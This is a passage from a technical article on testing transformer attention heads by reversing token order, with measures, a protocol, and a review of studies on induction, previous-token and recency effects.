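Reversing a text of n tokens moves the token at position j to position n + 1 − j. Two tokens that were r places apart stay r places apart, but in the opposite order. Shuffling disrupts both distance and order. After a shuffle, two neighboring tokens are still neighbors with probability 2/n, and still neighbors in their original order with probability 1/n. In a text of 20 tokens, these probabilities are 10% and 5%.

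With a causal mask, reversing the whole text gives each token a completely different set of tokens to attend to. A token can now see only the tokens that used to follow it, and the last token moves to the front, where it sees only itself. It is easier to compare the two orders if the query stays in place and only the m tokens before it are reversed. A token at offset d then moves to offset

$$d^*=m+1-d .$$

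Tokens farther back than m do not move, so the m most recent tokens are still the m most recent.

In "Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage and Ada", reversing the four tokens before the last one gives "Ada Lovelace and Babbage Charles met Ada". The word "and" moves from offset 1 to offset 4, and "Babbage" moves from 2 to 3. If the number of reversed tokens is odd, the middle one stays where it is.

A reversal is also a set of swaps that exchanges offset 1 with offset m, offset 2 with offset m − 1, and so on. Urrutia and colleagues justify their block-swap scores by noting that swaps can build any permutation. Reversal tests the same property, but each swap corresponds to a known pair of distances.

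### How much attention moves

Let a(d) be the attention weight at offset d before the reversal and a′(d) the weight at the same offset afterwards. For tokens outside the window, set d* = d. Two sums over all the tokens in view then describe what the head did:

$$M_{\text{pos}}=\tfrac12\sum_d\lvert a'(d)-a(d)\rvert,\qquad M_{\text{tok}}=\tfrac12\sum_d\lvert a'(d^*)-a(d)\rvert .$$

M_pos is the share of attention that moved to different positions, and M_tok is the share that moved to different tokens. The factor of one half corrects for counting moved attention twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Both measures are total variation distances. The post *positional kernels of attention heads* uses the same distance to check an approximation to GPT-2's first-layer keys. The approximation typically shifts about 5% of the attention.

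M_pos is zero for a perfectly positional head, and M_tok is zero for a perfectly symbolic head. Both can be zero only if the weights are symmetric about the middle of the window, as they are for a uniform head.

For example, two positional heads might give all their attention to the four tokens before the query. The sharp head has weights of 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 at offsets 1 to 4, and the broad head has 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. Reversing the four tokens keeps the weight at each offset the same but changes which token receives it.

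| Token's original offset | Sharp head, before | Sharp head, after | Broad head, before | Broad head, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

For the sharp head, the differences are 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.90, so M_tok is 0.92. For the broad head, they are 0.10, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10, so M_tok is 0.14. Both heads have an M_pos of zero. When weights fall steadily with distance, as they do here, no other reordering moves more attention than reversal. On average, a random shuffle of the four tokens would move 0.68 of the sharp head's attention and 0.09 of the broad head's.

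M_tok alone does not identify a previous-token head. A head with the sharp head's weights in the opposite order, 0.91 at offset 4 and 0.01 at offset 1, would also score 0.92. The offset profile distinguishes this head, which peaks at offset 4, from the sharp head, which peaks at offset 1. But the profile does not show why a head attends to the previous token. The head might be responding to grammar or joining the parts of a name. Reversal tests whether the head depends on content, because such a head should attend to the same tokens in their new places. Identifying a previous-token head therefore requires a peak at offset 1, a low M_pos and a high M_tok.

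The length of the window also matters. The next table gives M_tok for the four invented heads from the earlier comparison of offset profiles, assuming all four are perfectly positional.

| Head | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 20 | m = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two-back | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Slowly decaying | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
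| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a window of three, the two-back head hardly responds, because reversal leaves its preferred token in the middle. With a window of 99, the slowly decaying head looks almost as sharp as the previous-token head, because reversal replaces its recent tokens with very distant ones. Windows of about 4 to 20 tokens separate sharp heads from broad ones here. The profiles of the previous-token head and the two-back head distinguish them more clearly than any window in the table does.

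### Predictions for each type

After the reversal, a previous-token head at the query should attend to the token that used to be at offset m. In the example, it switches from "and" to "met". At each token inside the reversed window except the first, the head should attend to the token that used to come next. At "Babbage", for instance, it switches from "Charles" to "and". At the first token of the reversed window, it attends to the last token before the window.

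If the m tokens before the current one are reversed, a head fixed on offset r should switch to the token that was originally m + 1 − r back, or stay on the same token if r is greater than m. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a theoretical model whose first layer has k such heads, one for each offset from 1 to k, all of which ignore token content. After ten tokens are reversed, its offset-1 head should attend to the token originally ten back, and its offset-2 head to the one originally nine back.

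After the token order is reversed, a broad-kernel head should give each position the same weight as before. If the window is short compared with the kernel, the head's output should change little, because it averages nearly the same tokens with nearly the same weights.

A symbolic head's attention should follow each token from offset d to m + 1 − d. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give a simple example of such a head in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small models, each with a single head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one. Removing the position-dependent part of the scores barely changed average accuracy, which was 0.9992 before and 0.9993 after.

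If the input is 22, 21, 20 and then 5 as the query, such a head should give the three larger numbers weights of about 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. Reversing those three numbers should change the weights to 0.06, 0.21 and 0.73, so M_pos is 0.67 and M_tok is zero. Averaged over random inputs, this head's offset profile is almost flat, like that of a uniform head, but reversing individual inputs distinguishes the two.

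Some heads fall between these types. A head that attends to the most recent punctuation mark should follow the mark to its new position if the window contains only one. If the window contains two, reversal changes which is more recent, and the head should switch to the other.

As with swaps, an induction head's response depends on whether the experimenter reverses the tokens or the vectors. Suppose the text is K A B C D E A, where the final A is the query. The head attends to B, at offset 4, because B follows the earlier A. Reversing the six tokens before the query gives E D C B A K A. If the model runs again on this text, the head should attend to K, which now follows the earlier A and is at offset 1. This test alone therefore can't distinguish the induction head from a previous-token head. If the experimenter reverses only the vectors entering the head, it should still attend to B, which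 is now at offset 3.

This prediction depends on previous-token heads supplying the keys. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that removing both previous-token heads from a model with 127 million parameters lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

Trained induction heads can also respond to more than the previous token. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in a prompt for Qwen2.5-1.5B and scrambled the third repetition. Two induction heads in layer 15 almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy. Such a head may ignore a reversed passage instead of attending to the token that now follows the match.

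*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes a related type, the anti-induction head, which helps a model copy text backwards. It attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token before that occurrence, which a previous-token head has stored there. In the example, an anti-induction head should follow the earlier A from offset 5 to offset 2 when the order is reversed. Its attention therefore looks symbolic, but the token it retrieves should change from K to B.

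| Label | Prediction when the m tokens before the query are reversed | Result that would refute the label |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Most attention stays at offset 1 | Most attention follows the old previous token to offset m |
| Fixed offset r | Most attention stays at offset r | The preferred offset changes with the tokens |
| Broad kernel | Attention stays spread out, with the same weights by position | In individual texts, attention concentrates on a few tokens and follows them |
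| Symbolic | Attention follows each token to its new offset | Uneven weights stay at the same positions |
| Induction | After a rerun, attention goes to the token that used to precede the match, or leaves the reversed passage | The head keeps the same pattern in text without repeats |

The closest published measurement is in *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). *ReverseEOL* put texts into a prompt for LLaMA-2-7B in forward and reversed word order and measured attention from the prompt's last token. The average attention across relative positions in the text was nearly identical in the two orders. Positional heads would produce this result, but so could symbolic heads whose preferred tokens appear in different places in different texts. The result also provides little evidence about previous-token heads, because the last token follows several fixed words of the prompt, which makes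 its previous token the same in both orders.

### A protocol

The following test combines reversal with the other measures.

1. Prepare random tokens and natural text in which every word is a single token. Leave the first 25 or so tokens of each sequence unchanged, since traces of absolute position are strongest there.
2. Choose a query token and keep it at the same position throughout. Except when testing for induction, make sure it does not also appear in the window. Otherwise reversal could put two copies next to each other, which disrupts previous-token heads such as 2.2 and 3.3 in GPT-2 Small.
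3. Measure each head's offset profile on the original texts.
4. Reverse windows of several lengths, including even ones, and calculate M_pos and M_tok for each text before averaging. Do this once by permuting keys inside the model and once by running it on the reversed tokens.
5. Shuffle the same windows as a control. Reversal keeps neighbors together and shuffling usually separates them, so a head that responds only to shuffling probably depends on which tokens are adjacent but not on their order.
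6. Ablate the head in both the original and the reversed order, and compare the effect on the model's loss.

Keeping the query's position fixed is especially important in models with learned absolute embeddings. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports tests that added 16, 64 or 256 to every position index in a 512-token text without changing the tokens. In four GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, this changed the top prediction at 14% to 87% of positions. In four models with RoPE, attention scores changed only by rounding error. If a reversed prompt is also longer than the original, the added length could therefore look like an effect of reversal.

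The last step asks whether the head matters more in one order than in the other:

$$I=\big(L_{\text{rev, ablated}}-L_{\text{rev}}\big)-\big(L_{\text{orig, ablated}}-L_{\text{orig}}\big),$$

where L is the loss. If I is zero, the ablation does equal damage in both orders. In natural text, I should be negative for a previous-token head that joins familiar pairs such as "Charles Babbage", because the reversed pair is less useful to the model. For a head that averages many recent tokens, it should be close to zero when the window is short. A sequence of random tokens that repeats once provides a check. Reversing the whole sequence produces another random sequence that repeats once, so I should average about zero for every head.

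Veitsman and colleagues used a similar design to compare forward and backward copying. Removing induction heads severely damaged forward copying but had little effect on backward copying, and removing anti-induction heads did the opposite. In their account, both circuits use the same previous-token heads, so removing those heads should damage copying in both directions. A similar effect in both directions would therefore not be evidence against calling them previous-token heads.

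The weights can help choose which head to ablate. Li measured how strongly each earlier head's output overlaps with what an induction head's queries and keys read. Head 4.11 ranked first for all three induction heads tested in GPT-2 Small, and head 5.2 ranked first for all three in Pythia-410m.

### Changed vectors in later layers

The difference between permuting tokens and permuting keys matters for every type of head in later layers, not only induction heads. A head may attend to a different token because the distance changed, or because the reordered text gave that token a different vector.

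*Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) separates the two effects. The method takes the queries, keys and values from both the original and the reordered prompt and removes the RoPE rotations from the queries and keys. It then combines each set of vectors with each set of positions. This gives four outputs. Write o for an output, with the first index for the positions and the second for the vectors, where 0 means original and 1 means reordered. The total change is

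$$o^{11}-o^{00}=\underbrace{(o^{10}-o^{00})}_{\text{position}}+\underbrace{(o^{01}-o^{00})}_{\text{vectors}}+\underbrace{(o^{11}-o^{10}-o^{01}+o^{00})}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

The test reordered the worked examples in a prompt. The table gives the results for one task, based on 256 sets of prompts per layer.

| Layer | Share from position | Share from changed vectors | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
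| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 14 | 0.099 | 0.935 | −0.034 |
| 21 | 0.028 | 0.964 | 0.009 |

By layer 14, new positions account for only about a tenth of the change, so simply rerunning the model on reversed tokens would reveal little about how a head in that layer uses distance. The first of the two versions in step 4 avoids this problem by keeping the original vectors and changing only their positions. These figures describe whole attention outputs after examples are reordered, so the shares for an individual previous-token head could be very different.

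Learned embeddings have no rotations to remove. A rough alternative is to estimate the average key at each position from many texts, then subtract the old position's average from each moved key and add the new position's average. This has the same limitations as the positional kernels described earlier.

### Chains of previous-token heads

The reversal test must also account for previous-token heads that work in a chain, passing information from layer to layer. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of such chains in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

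The input consisted of eight random tokens arranged in four different orders, or chunks. Each chunk appeared eight times, and the chunks were in random order. The same token could have a different successor in each chunk, so an induction head that matched only the current token could not single out the right successor to attend to.

Head 4 of layer 13 attends only to the previous token. Even so, a simple classifier that Saanum and colleagues trained on the head's output could tell whether the current chunk was the same as the one before, with more than 90% accuracy. When they ablated the head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose the one from the right chunk.

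If the ablated head had supplied only the previous token's identity, the induction head should have had trouble finding successors at all. Other previous-token heads probably still provided that information, while the ablated head provided the wider context. Chains are a plausible explanation, but the same model also has a head in layer 14 that attends directly to several preceding tokens, so context can reach later tokens in more than one way.

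Chains make reversal results harder to interpret. After the m tokens before the query are reversed, a chain of two previous-token heads and a single two-back head should both deliver information from the token originally at offset m − 1. The model's predictions, or even the output of the last head in the chain, may therefore change in the same way in both cases.

Classifying each head by its attention weights, rather than by the information in its output, avoids this problem. Ablating the earlier previous-token head tests whether information from two tokens back arrives through a chain. The ablation should break the chain but leave a direct two-back head in the same layer or an earlier one largely unaffected.

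### Unfamiliar text and broken words

Reversed natural text is unlike almost anything in a model's training data, so the model may fail on it for reasons unrelated to a particular head. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that scores the correctness of reasoning, with a RoPE backbone that had never seen reversed text. On reversed input, the model did no better than chance at telling correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar order rather than to a lack of useful information in the reversed text.

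Random tokens avoid this problem. If every token is drawn independently from the same distribution, a sequence and its reverse are equally likely, so neither order is more familiar. If a head responds to reversal in both random and natural text, unfamiliar phrasing is probably not the cause. The shuffled control also helps in natural text, although shuffled and reversed text may be unfamiliar in different ways.

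Reversing token order also destroys words that are split into several tokens. For example, "sap" followed by "iens" becomes "iens" followed by "sap". Lin and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their method represents a sentence as the average of two vectors, one from the original text and one from a reordered copy. With their simplest prompt, the original text alone scored 74.88 on sentence similarity tests.

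| Reordered copy | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 78.69 | 75.74 |
| Shuffled | 76.74 | 75.89 |

Reversing whole words helped much more than shuffling them, but this advantage disappeared when the method reordered tokens instead of words. The scores measure the whole model, not the contribution of individual heads.

Reversing whole words keeps their pieces in order, but the formula m + 1 − d no longer holds for individual tokens. At "iens", a previous-token head would still attend to "sap", and so would a subword joiner, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as a head that attends only to earlier pieces of the current word. Word reversal would therefore make a previous-token head look less responsive than it is, and could make it look like a subword joiner.

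When text is reordered can also affect training. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) compared models trained on shuffled text and found that shuffling after splitting the text into word pieces changed attention patterns in the early layers.

The simplest remedy is to use only words that are single tokens. Veitsman and colleagues similarly used letters and digits separated by spaces, so that each character was its own token. Adding a few words of several tokens helps distinguish a previous-token head from a subword joiner. From the first token of such a word, a previous-token head should attend to the word before, while a subword joiner has no earlier piece of the word to attend to.

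### Attention to the first token

Reversing the whole text can also disturb the attention that many heads give to the first token. Inputs often begin with a special start token, so its identity and position normally go together. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated them by swapping the start token with the token at position 16 in 64-token passages. In the three models tested, the start token still drew strong attention after the move, but the first position also kept drawing attention when it held an ordinary token. A head could therefore look partly symbolic and partly positional for reasons unrelated to the distance it prefers.

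Position seems to be especially important in GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that in layers 4 to 11, the key for the first position lines up with a constant part of the queries, while the keys for other positions tend to point the opposite way. Attention to the first position persists on random token sequences, according to work described in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026).

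Removing the start token can damage the model so much that a change in a head's attention is hard to separate from the model's general failure. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a model trained with a start token always at the beginning. Removing the token lowered a measure of attention to the first token from 90.84% to 0.05%, but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

It is better to keep the start token and the first few ordinary tokens in place, outside the reversed window. M_tok should be reported both with and without the attention they receive. The head in the earlier example gives 55% of its attention to the first token and 40% to the previous one. If the other 5% goes to the query itself, M_tok would be 0.40 with the first token and 0.89 without it. The lower figure could make the head look fairly broad.

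## Recall from shuffled lists: the next token, the one before, and recency

Researchers have published few measurements of how reversing token order affects attention heads, but several groups have run a related test on large models. They repeat one word from a shuffled list and record which of the listed words the model predicts next.

### The lag test

The test comes from research on human memory. After recalling one word from a list, people tend to recall another that was near it. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues looked for the same tendency in language models in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026). They gave each model 500 common single-token English words in random order, then repeated the word at index 250, counting from zero. They recorded the probability of each listed word as the next token.

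A word's lag is its signed distance from the first occurrence of the repeated word. In "lamp river stone bread cloud stone", "bread" is at lag +1, "river" at −1 and "lamp" at −2.

In any single list, word meaning would hide the effect of position. After "blue", a model may favor "sky" wherever "sky" appears in the list. Bajaj and colleagues therefore averaged over 5,000 random orders. Suppose the model's preference for word w after word r is b(r, w), the effect of lag ℓ is f(ℓ), and the two simply add. Every other word is equally likely to be at each lag, so the average probability is

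$$\bar p(\ell)=f(\ell)+\frac{1}{500\cdot 499}\sum_{r\ne w}b(r,w),\qquad \ell\ne 0 .$$

The second term is the same at every lag, so any remaining differences come from position. Lag 0 is an exception, because the word there is always the repeated word.

Lag is different from offset. The final token is at index 500, so a word at lag ℓ is at offset 250 − ℓ. The previous token is at lag +249, and a head that always attends 249 tokens back attends to the word at lag +1.

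### The peak at lag +1

Bajaj and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b had a clear peak at lag +1, as did the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Base Mistral peaked at lag 0, so it tended to repeat the current word. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B had nearly flat profiles. No model had a peak at −1, whereas people favor lag +1 most, then −1, then +2. Some models also gave slightly more probability to the last words of the list.

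To find the cause, the researchers removed heads in order of their induction scores. A head's induction score is its average attention, during the second copy of a repeated sequence, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. As a control, they removed random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability at lag +1. The "before" figures are for intact base models and for instruction-tuned models with one random head removed.

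| Model | Before | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
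| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

If a model spread all its probability evenly over the list, each word would get 0.2%. Removing induction heads sharply reduced the peak wherever there was one. In base Gemma, the peak fell abruptly from 5.3% with 20 heads removed to 0.2% with 30. Removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number throughout the model, so the heads responsible are probably spread across many layers.

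The control result is less clear in base Gemma, which had the largest peak, because removing 100 random heads did almost as much damage. The induction scores are also puzzling, averaging 0.54 in base Mistral with a standard deviation of only 0.06. That would mean most heads put about half their attention on the same token, but previous-token heads and heads that attend to the start of the text should score near zero. The ranking may therefore not reliably separate induction heads from other heads.

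### Why removing random heads can raise the peak

Removing heads at random raised the probability at lag +1 in every model except base Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the removed heads had been opposing or diluting the effect of the induction heads.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes "anti-induction" heads, which find an earlier match and lower the probability of the token that followed it. The strongest example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. These heads are different from the backward-copying heads described earlier. They attend to the same token as an induction head, so a score based on attention would probably rank them highly and keep them out of the random set.

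Dilution is therefore the more likely explanation. All heads write to the same residual stream, which the model normalizes before making its prediction, so the induction heads' output may have a larger effect on that prediction when other heads contribute less. The choice of heads may also matter. In instruction-tuned Llama, the probability rose to 0.97% with 20 random heads removed but was only 0.17% with 100 removed.

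The increase does not show that the peak is independent of previous-token heads. Llama has 1,024 heads, so removing 100 at random from the 724 outside the top 300 leaves any given one of those 724 in place 86% of the time.

### A stronger cue

Llama can recall the next item despite its flat profile. Bajaj and colleagues also gave Llama and Qwen prompts that alternated 14-letter lists with exact copies, and had them copy the tenth list. After recalling a letter, instruction-tuned Llama continued with the next one 98% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 28%, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 90%. Instruction-tuned Qwen scored 0% with 50 induction heads removed and 100% with 50 random heads removed, but removing 100 random heads also reduced its score to 0%.

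One repeated word is a weak cue that a whole list is about to repeat. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that a token following a two-token match gets more than twice as much attention as one following a single-token match, averaged over all the heads in a model. The copying task includes these longer matches and nine examples of what to do.

### Lag profiles of individual heads

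Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured a lag profile for each attention head. They trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium from scratch on Wikipedia text, and GPT-2 Small on two larger web datasets. The test sequence was 500 frequent tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 in the same order. They computed each head's profile by averaging its attention scores from tokens in the second copy to tokens at each lag in the first.

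Most heads came to attend more to recent tokens (recency), the start of the list (primacy), tokens near the match, or some combination of these. In the models trained on Wikipedia text, early layers mainly showed recency and primacy, while later layers showed recency and a peak near the match.

The peak fell off gradually on the positive side but not on the negative side. In GPT-2 Small, an exponential fit gave an average decay constant of 3.1 tokens, so the extra score at lag +4 was about 38% of that at +1. A perfect previous-token head would support a match only at +1, because each token would record only its immediate predecessor. The gradual falloff suggests that other heads record tokens farther back.

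The look-back-two head described earlier does this in a two-layer model. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tested it with sequences of the form A X B … C X D … A X. Matching X alone doesn't distinguish B from D, but the model gave B a probability of 6.5% and D 1.3%. The advantage shrank as the shared stretch grew, and disappeared for sequences of six tokens.

Patching individual heads, by replacing their activations with those from a different prompt, then showed that both the previous-token head and the look-back-two head mattered for sequences of three tokens. For sequences of four or five, the look-back-two head was the most important head in the first layer. Recall of the next token can therefore depend heavily on a distance-based head that is not a previous-token head.

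In the models that Mistry and colleagues trained, the probability of the next list item rose about tenfold after roughly 1,000 training iterations. Removing the heads with induction scores above 0.01, about 5% of the total, eliminated the effect. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller impact.

They also trained versions of GPT-2 Small with the position embeddings multiplied by different factors.

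| Multiplier | Heads counted as induction heads | Mean induction score | Mean recency slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0006 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.0038 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 |

Larger multipliers generally gave stronger induction and recency, though prediction quality hardly changed. The counts of induction heads are less reliable, because about seven of the 144 heads would qualify by chance. A head qualified if its score at lag +1 was the highest of the 21 lags from −10 to +10. The model without position embeddings had only six such heads.

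### Recency inside an induction head

An induction head can favor recent matches even without position embeddings. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* studied a two-layer model on sequences of the form A B … A C … A. After the final A, the model gave B and C similar probabilities when both were far back. When the second A was within four tokens of the final one, C became clearly more likely.

The induction head also gave more attention to later tokens in random sequences of up to 48 tokens. This trend remained after removing the position embeddings and almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads.

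The post tentatively attributes the trend to averaging. A first-layer head that attends evenly outputs the mean of all the value vectors so far. The mean of k unrelated vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of about √k, so the output at position 50 is about a fifth as long as at position 2. The length therefore indicates absolute position, though the post does not explain why a shorter vector would receive more attention.

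A head can therefore favor recent tokens without measuring distance, because attention scores that rise steadily toward later positions have the same effect as ALiBi's distance penalty.

The preference for recent tokens is not universal either. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) repeated one word many times with random words in between. All seven models they tested had a peak after each occurrence, but the height of the peaks varied with position. Mistral favored later occurrences and Falcon-Mamba earlier ones, while Gemma favored the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were more. Saanum and Schulz found that heads can differ even within one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one induction head favored the latest of several repetitions and another favored the first.

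### Retrieving the token before

In the lag test, a model that retrieved the token before the match would have a peak at −1. The absence of such a peak does not show that models cannot retrieve that token, because the prompt does not require it. Veitsman and colleagues tested this directly by giving models a string such as "k 4 r m 7" followed by the query "r", with examples showing whether to return the next token ("m") or the one before ("4"). Other tasks used queries that occurred several times, or required copying the whole string forward or backward.

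The experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The strings had 10 to 50 characters, with 1,500 strings at each length. In every matched comparison, the models were better at retrieving the next token than the one before, and better at copying forward than backward. The gap was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models but did not disappear. It also remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the models were not simply confusing the words "left" and "right".

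The architecture does not require this gap. A transformer can use the same previous-token heads for both directions, followed by an induction head to retrieve the next token or a backward-copying head to retrieve the one before. Veitsman and colleagues proved that neither direction is harder to express in a formal language designed for predicting which tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs.

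Fine-tuning also closed the gap between forward and backward retrieval. After fine-tuning on strings of up to 100 characters, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters retrieved tokens perfectly in both directions on strings of 101 to 200 characters, provided the query had occurred only once. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the backward-copying heads. Poor backward retrieval therefore more likely means that a model's backward-copying heads are weak, and is not evidence that the model lacks previous-token heads.

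Ordinary pretraining may not be the only cause of the forward advantage. *Anchor function* (2024) trained a transformer on artificial versions of the two tasks, with the answer two tokens before or after the match. The transformer consistently generalized better when the answer came after the match.

### Copying a list in reverse

A model can copy a list of different tokens backward by repeatedly retrieving the token that comes before the current one in the list. Small errors add up, so a model that is 99% accurate at each step copies a 50-token list without error about 61% of the time, and one that is 95% accurate does so about 8% of the time.

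Forward copying has another advantage. Suppose a separator follows the list and the model then writes the copy. For forward copying, the next token needed is always n tokens back. For backward copying, the required offsets are

$$1,\;3,\;5,\;\ldots,\;2n-1,$$

because each step moves the model one token forward and its target one token back. A head fixed on offset n could therefore copy a list of known length forward, but no fixed-offset head could copy it backward. In the task with 14-letter lists, the lists all had the same length, so such a head could in principle have helped.

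Repeated items make matching harder in both directions, because a single token no longer identifies one place in the list. Any list of more than ten digits must contain repeats. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found that six open models repeated lists of up to 50 digits almost perfectly, but the smaller models reversed lists less accurately beyond 15 to 20 digits.

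Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found that 54 open-weight models were on average 42 percentage points more accurate at recalling digits forward than backward. The gap in people was 5 points. The models reversed three-digit lists correctly 61% of the time, while people did so 96% of the time.

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. All nine performed near the ceiling, including on reversed digits. Some had only 8 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the lower *CogBattery* scores. The choice of models and prompts probably also matters.

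Veitsman and colleagues gave models a list of software changes, newest first, and asked them to repeat the lines in the same order or in reverse. Llama models reproduced the original order almost perfectly but did worse on the reverse. To reverse a list of longer items like these lines, a model has to copy each item forward and then jump back to the start of the one before it, so retrieving the preceding token at every step would not work.

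### What a lag profile can identify

A lag profile alone cannot distinguish matching from a preference for a fixed distance, because the repeated word is always at index 250. If the word were moved to index 200, a peak caused by matching would stay at the same lag, while one caused by a preference for a fixed distance would move. The predictions in the table follow from the definitions.

| Pattern in the original test | Possible source | After moving the repeated word to index 200 |
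|---|---|---|
| Peak at +1 | Induction head | Stays at +1 |
| Peak at +1 | Head fixed on offset 249 | Moves to +51 |
| Peak at −1 | Backward-copying head | Stays at −1 |
| Peak at −1 | Head fixed on offset 251 | Moves to +49 |
| Peak at +249 | Previous-token head that copies what it attends to | Moves to +299 |
| Gradual rise toward the end of the list | Broad kernel, or an induction head with recency | Still rises toward the end |

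The +1 peaks in *Beyond Semantics* appeared at many distances from the final token, so a single fixed offset cannot explain them. The usual induction circuit needs a previous-token head to produce such a peak. In a replication published with the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced that head's scores in two-layer models with exact attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the loss difference. But a peak in the predictions does not prove that a model has this circuit. Induction heads can also use copied position embeddings, and Mamba, one of the seven models in *Beyond Semantics*, has no attention heads.

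The lag test mostly fails to detect previous-token heads. Such a head would produce a peak at +249 only if it made the model more likely to repeat the token it attends to. In the induction circuit, the head instead stores information for a later head to use, so a flat profile near +249 is no evidence that previous-token heads are absent.

Reversing every list would not change the average profile either, since a reversed random list is still random. The effect would appear only when comparing individual lists. If the 500 words are reversed and the final word stays in place, an induction head should make the model favor the word that was originally at lag −1. A head fixed on offset 249 should make it favor the word originally at −2, because reversing an even number of words moves the repeated word by one place.

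## How reordered text changes a model's predictions

Researchers can reorder the input of a model trained on normal text and measure how much worse its predictions become, or they can train a new model on reordered text. These experiments are easy to confuse, but only the second shows what a model can learn from the new order, because the first model was trained only on normal text.

In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) continued training the pretrained Llama2-7B model on reversed text. Its loss started high and fell quickly. They also trained the same architecture from random weights on normal and reversed text together, and the loss curves for the two directions were almost identical.

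Loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 30 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

### Reordering distant text

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal, He and colleagues ran an early version of the first experiment on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and has no attention heads. They gave it 300 tokens of context and shuffled or reversed part of them. Reordering a 20-token stretch raised the loss considerably if it was within the last 20 tokens, and far less if it was farther back. Reordering everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect. Replacing those distant words with random text did raise the loss, so the network still used the words but not their order. Khandelwal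 and colleagues treat their losses as upper bounds, because training the network on reordered text would probably lower them.

Transformers gave a similar result. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) shuffled the first 256 of 512 tokens and measured how well the model predicted the rest. Predictions more than 50 tokens past the shuffled part were nearly as good as with normal text.

Distant text can help a model predict the next word through its words, their order or both. *Learning from Context* (2026) separates these effects using the sentence "The chef mixed the dough and put it in the oven". Suppose a model gives "oven" a probability of 20% after the full context, 5% after only the last four words, and 10% when the older words are present but shuffled. The older words then raise the log-probability of "oven" by ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 nats, and half of that, ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69,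 depends on their order. Because the last four words stay in place, the test gives little evidence about a previous-token head at the end of the text.

### Seven tokens in unknown order

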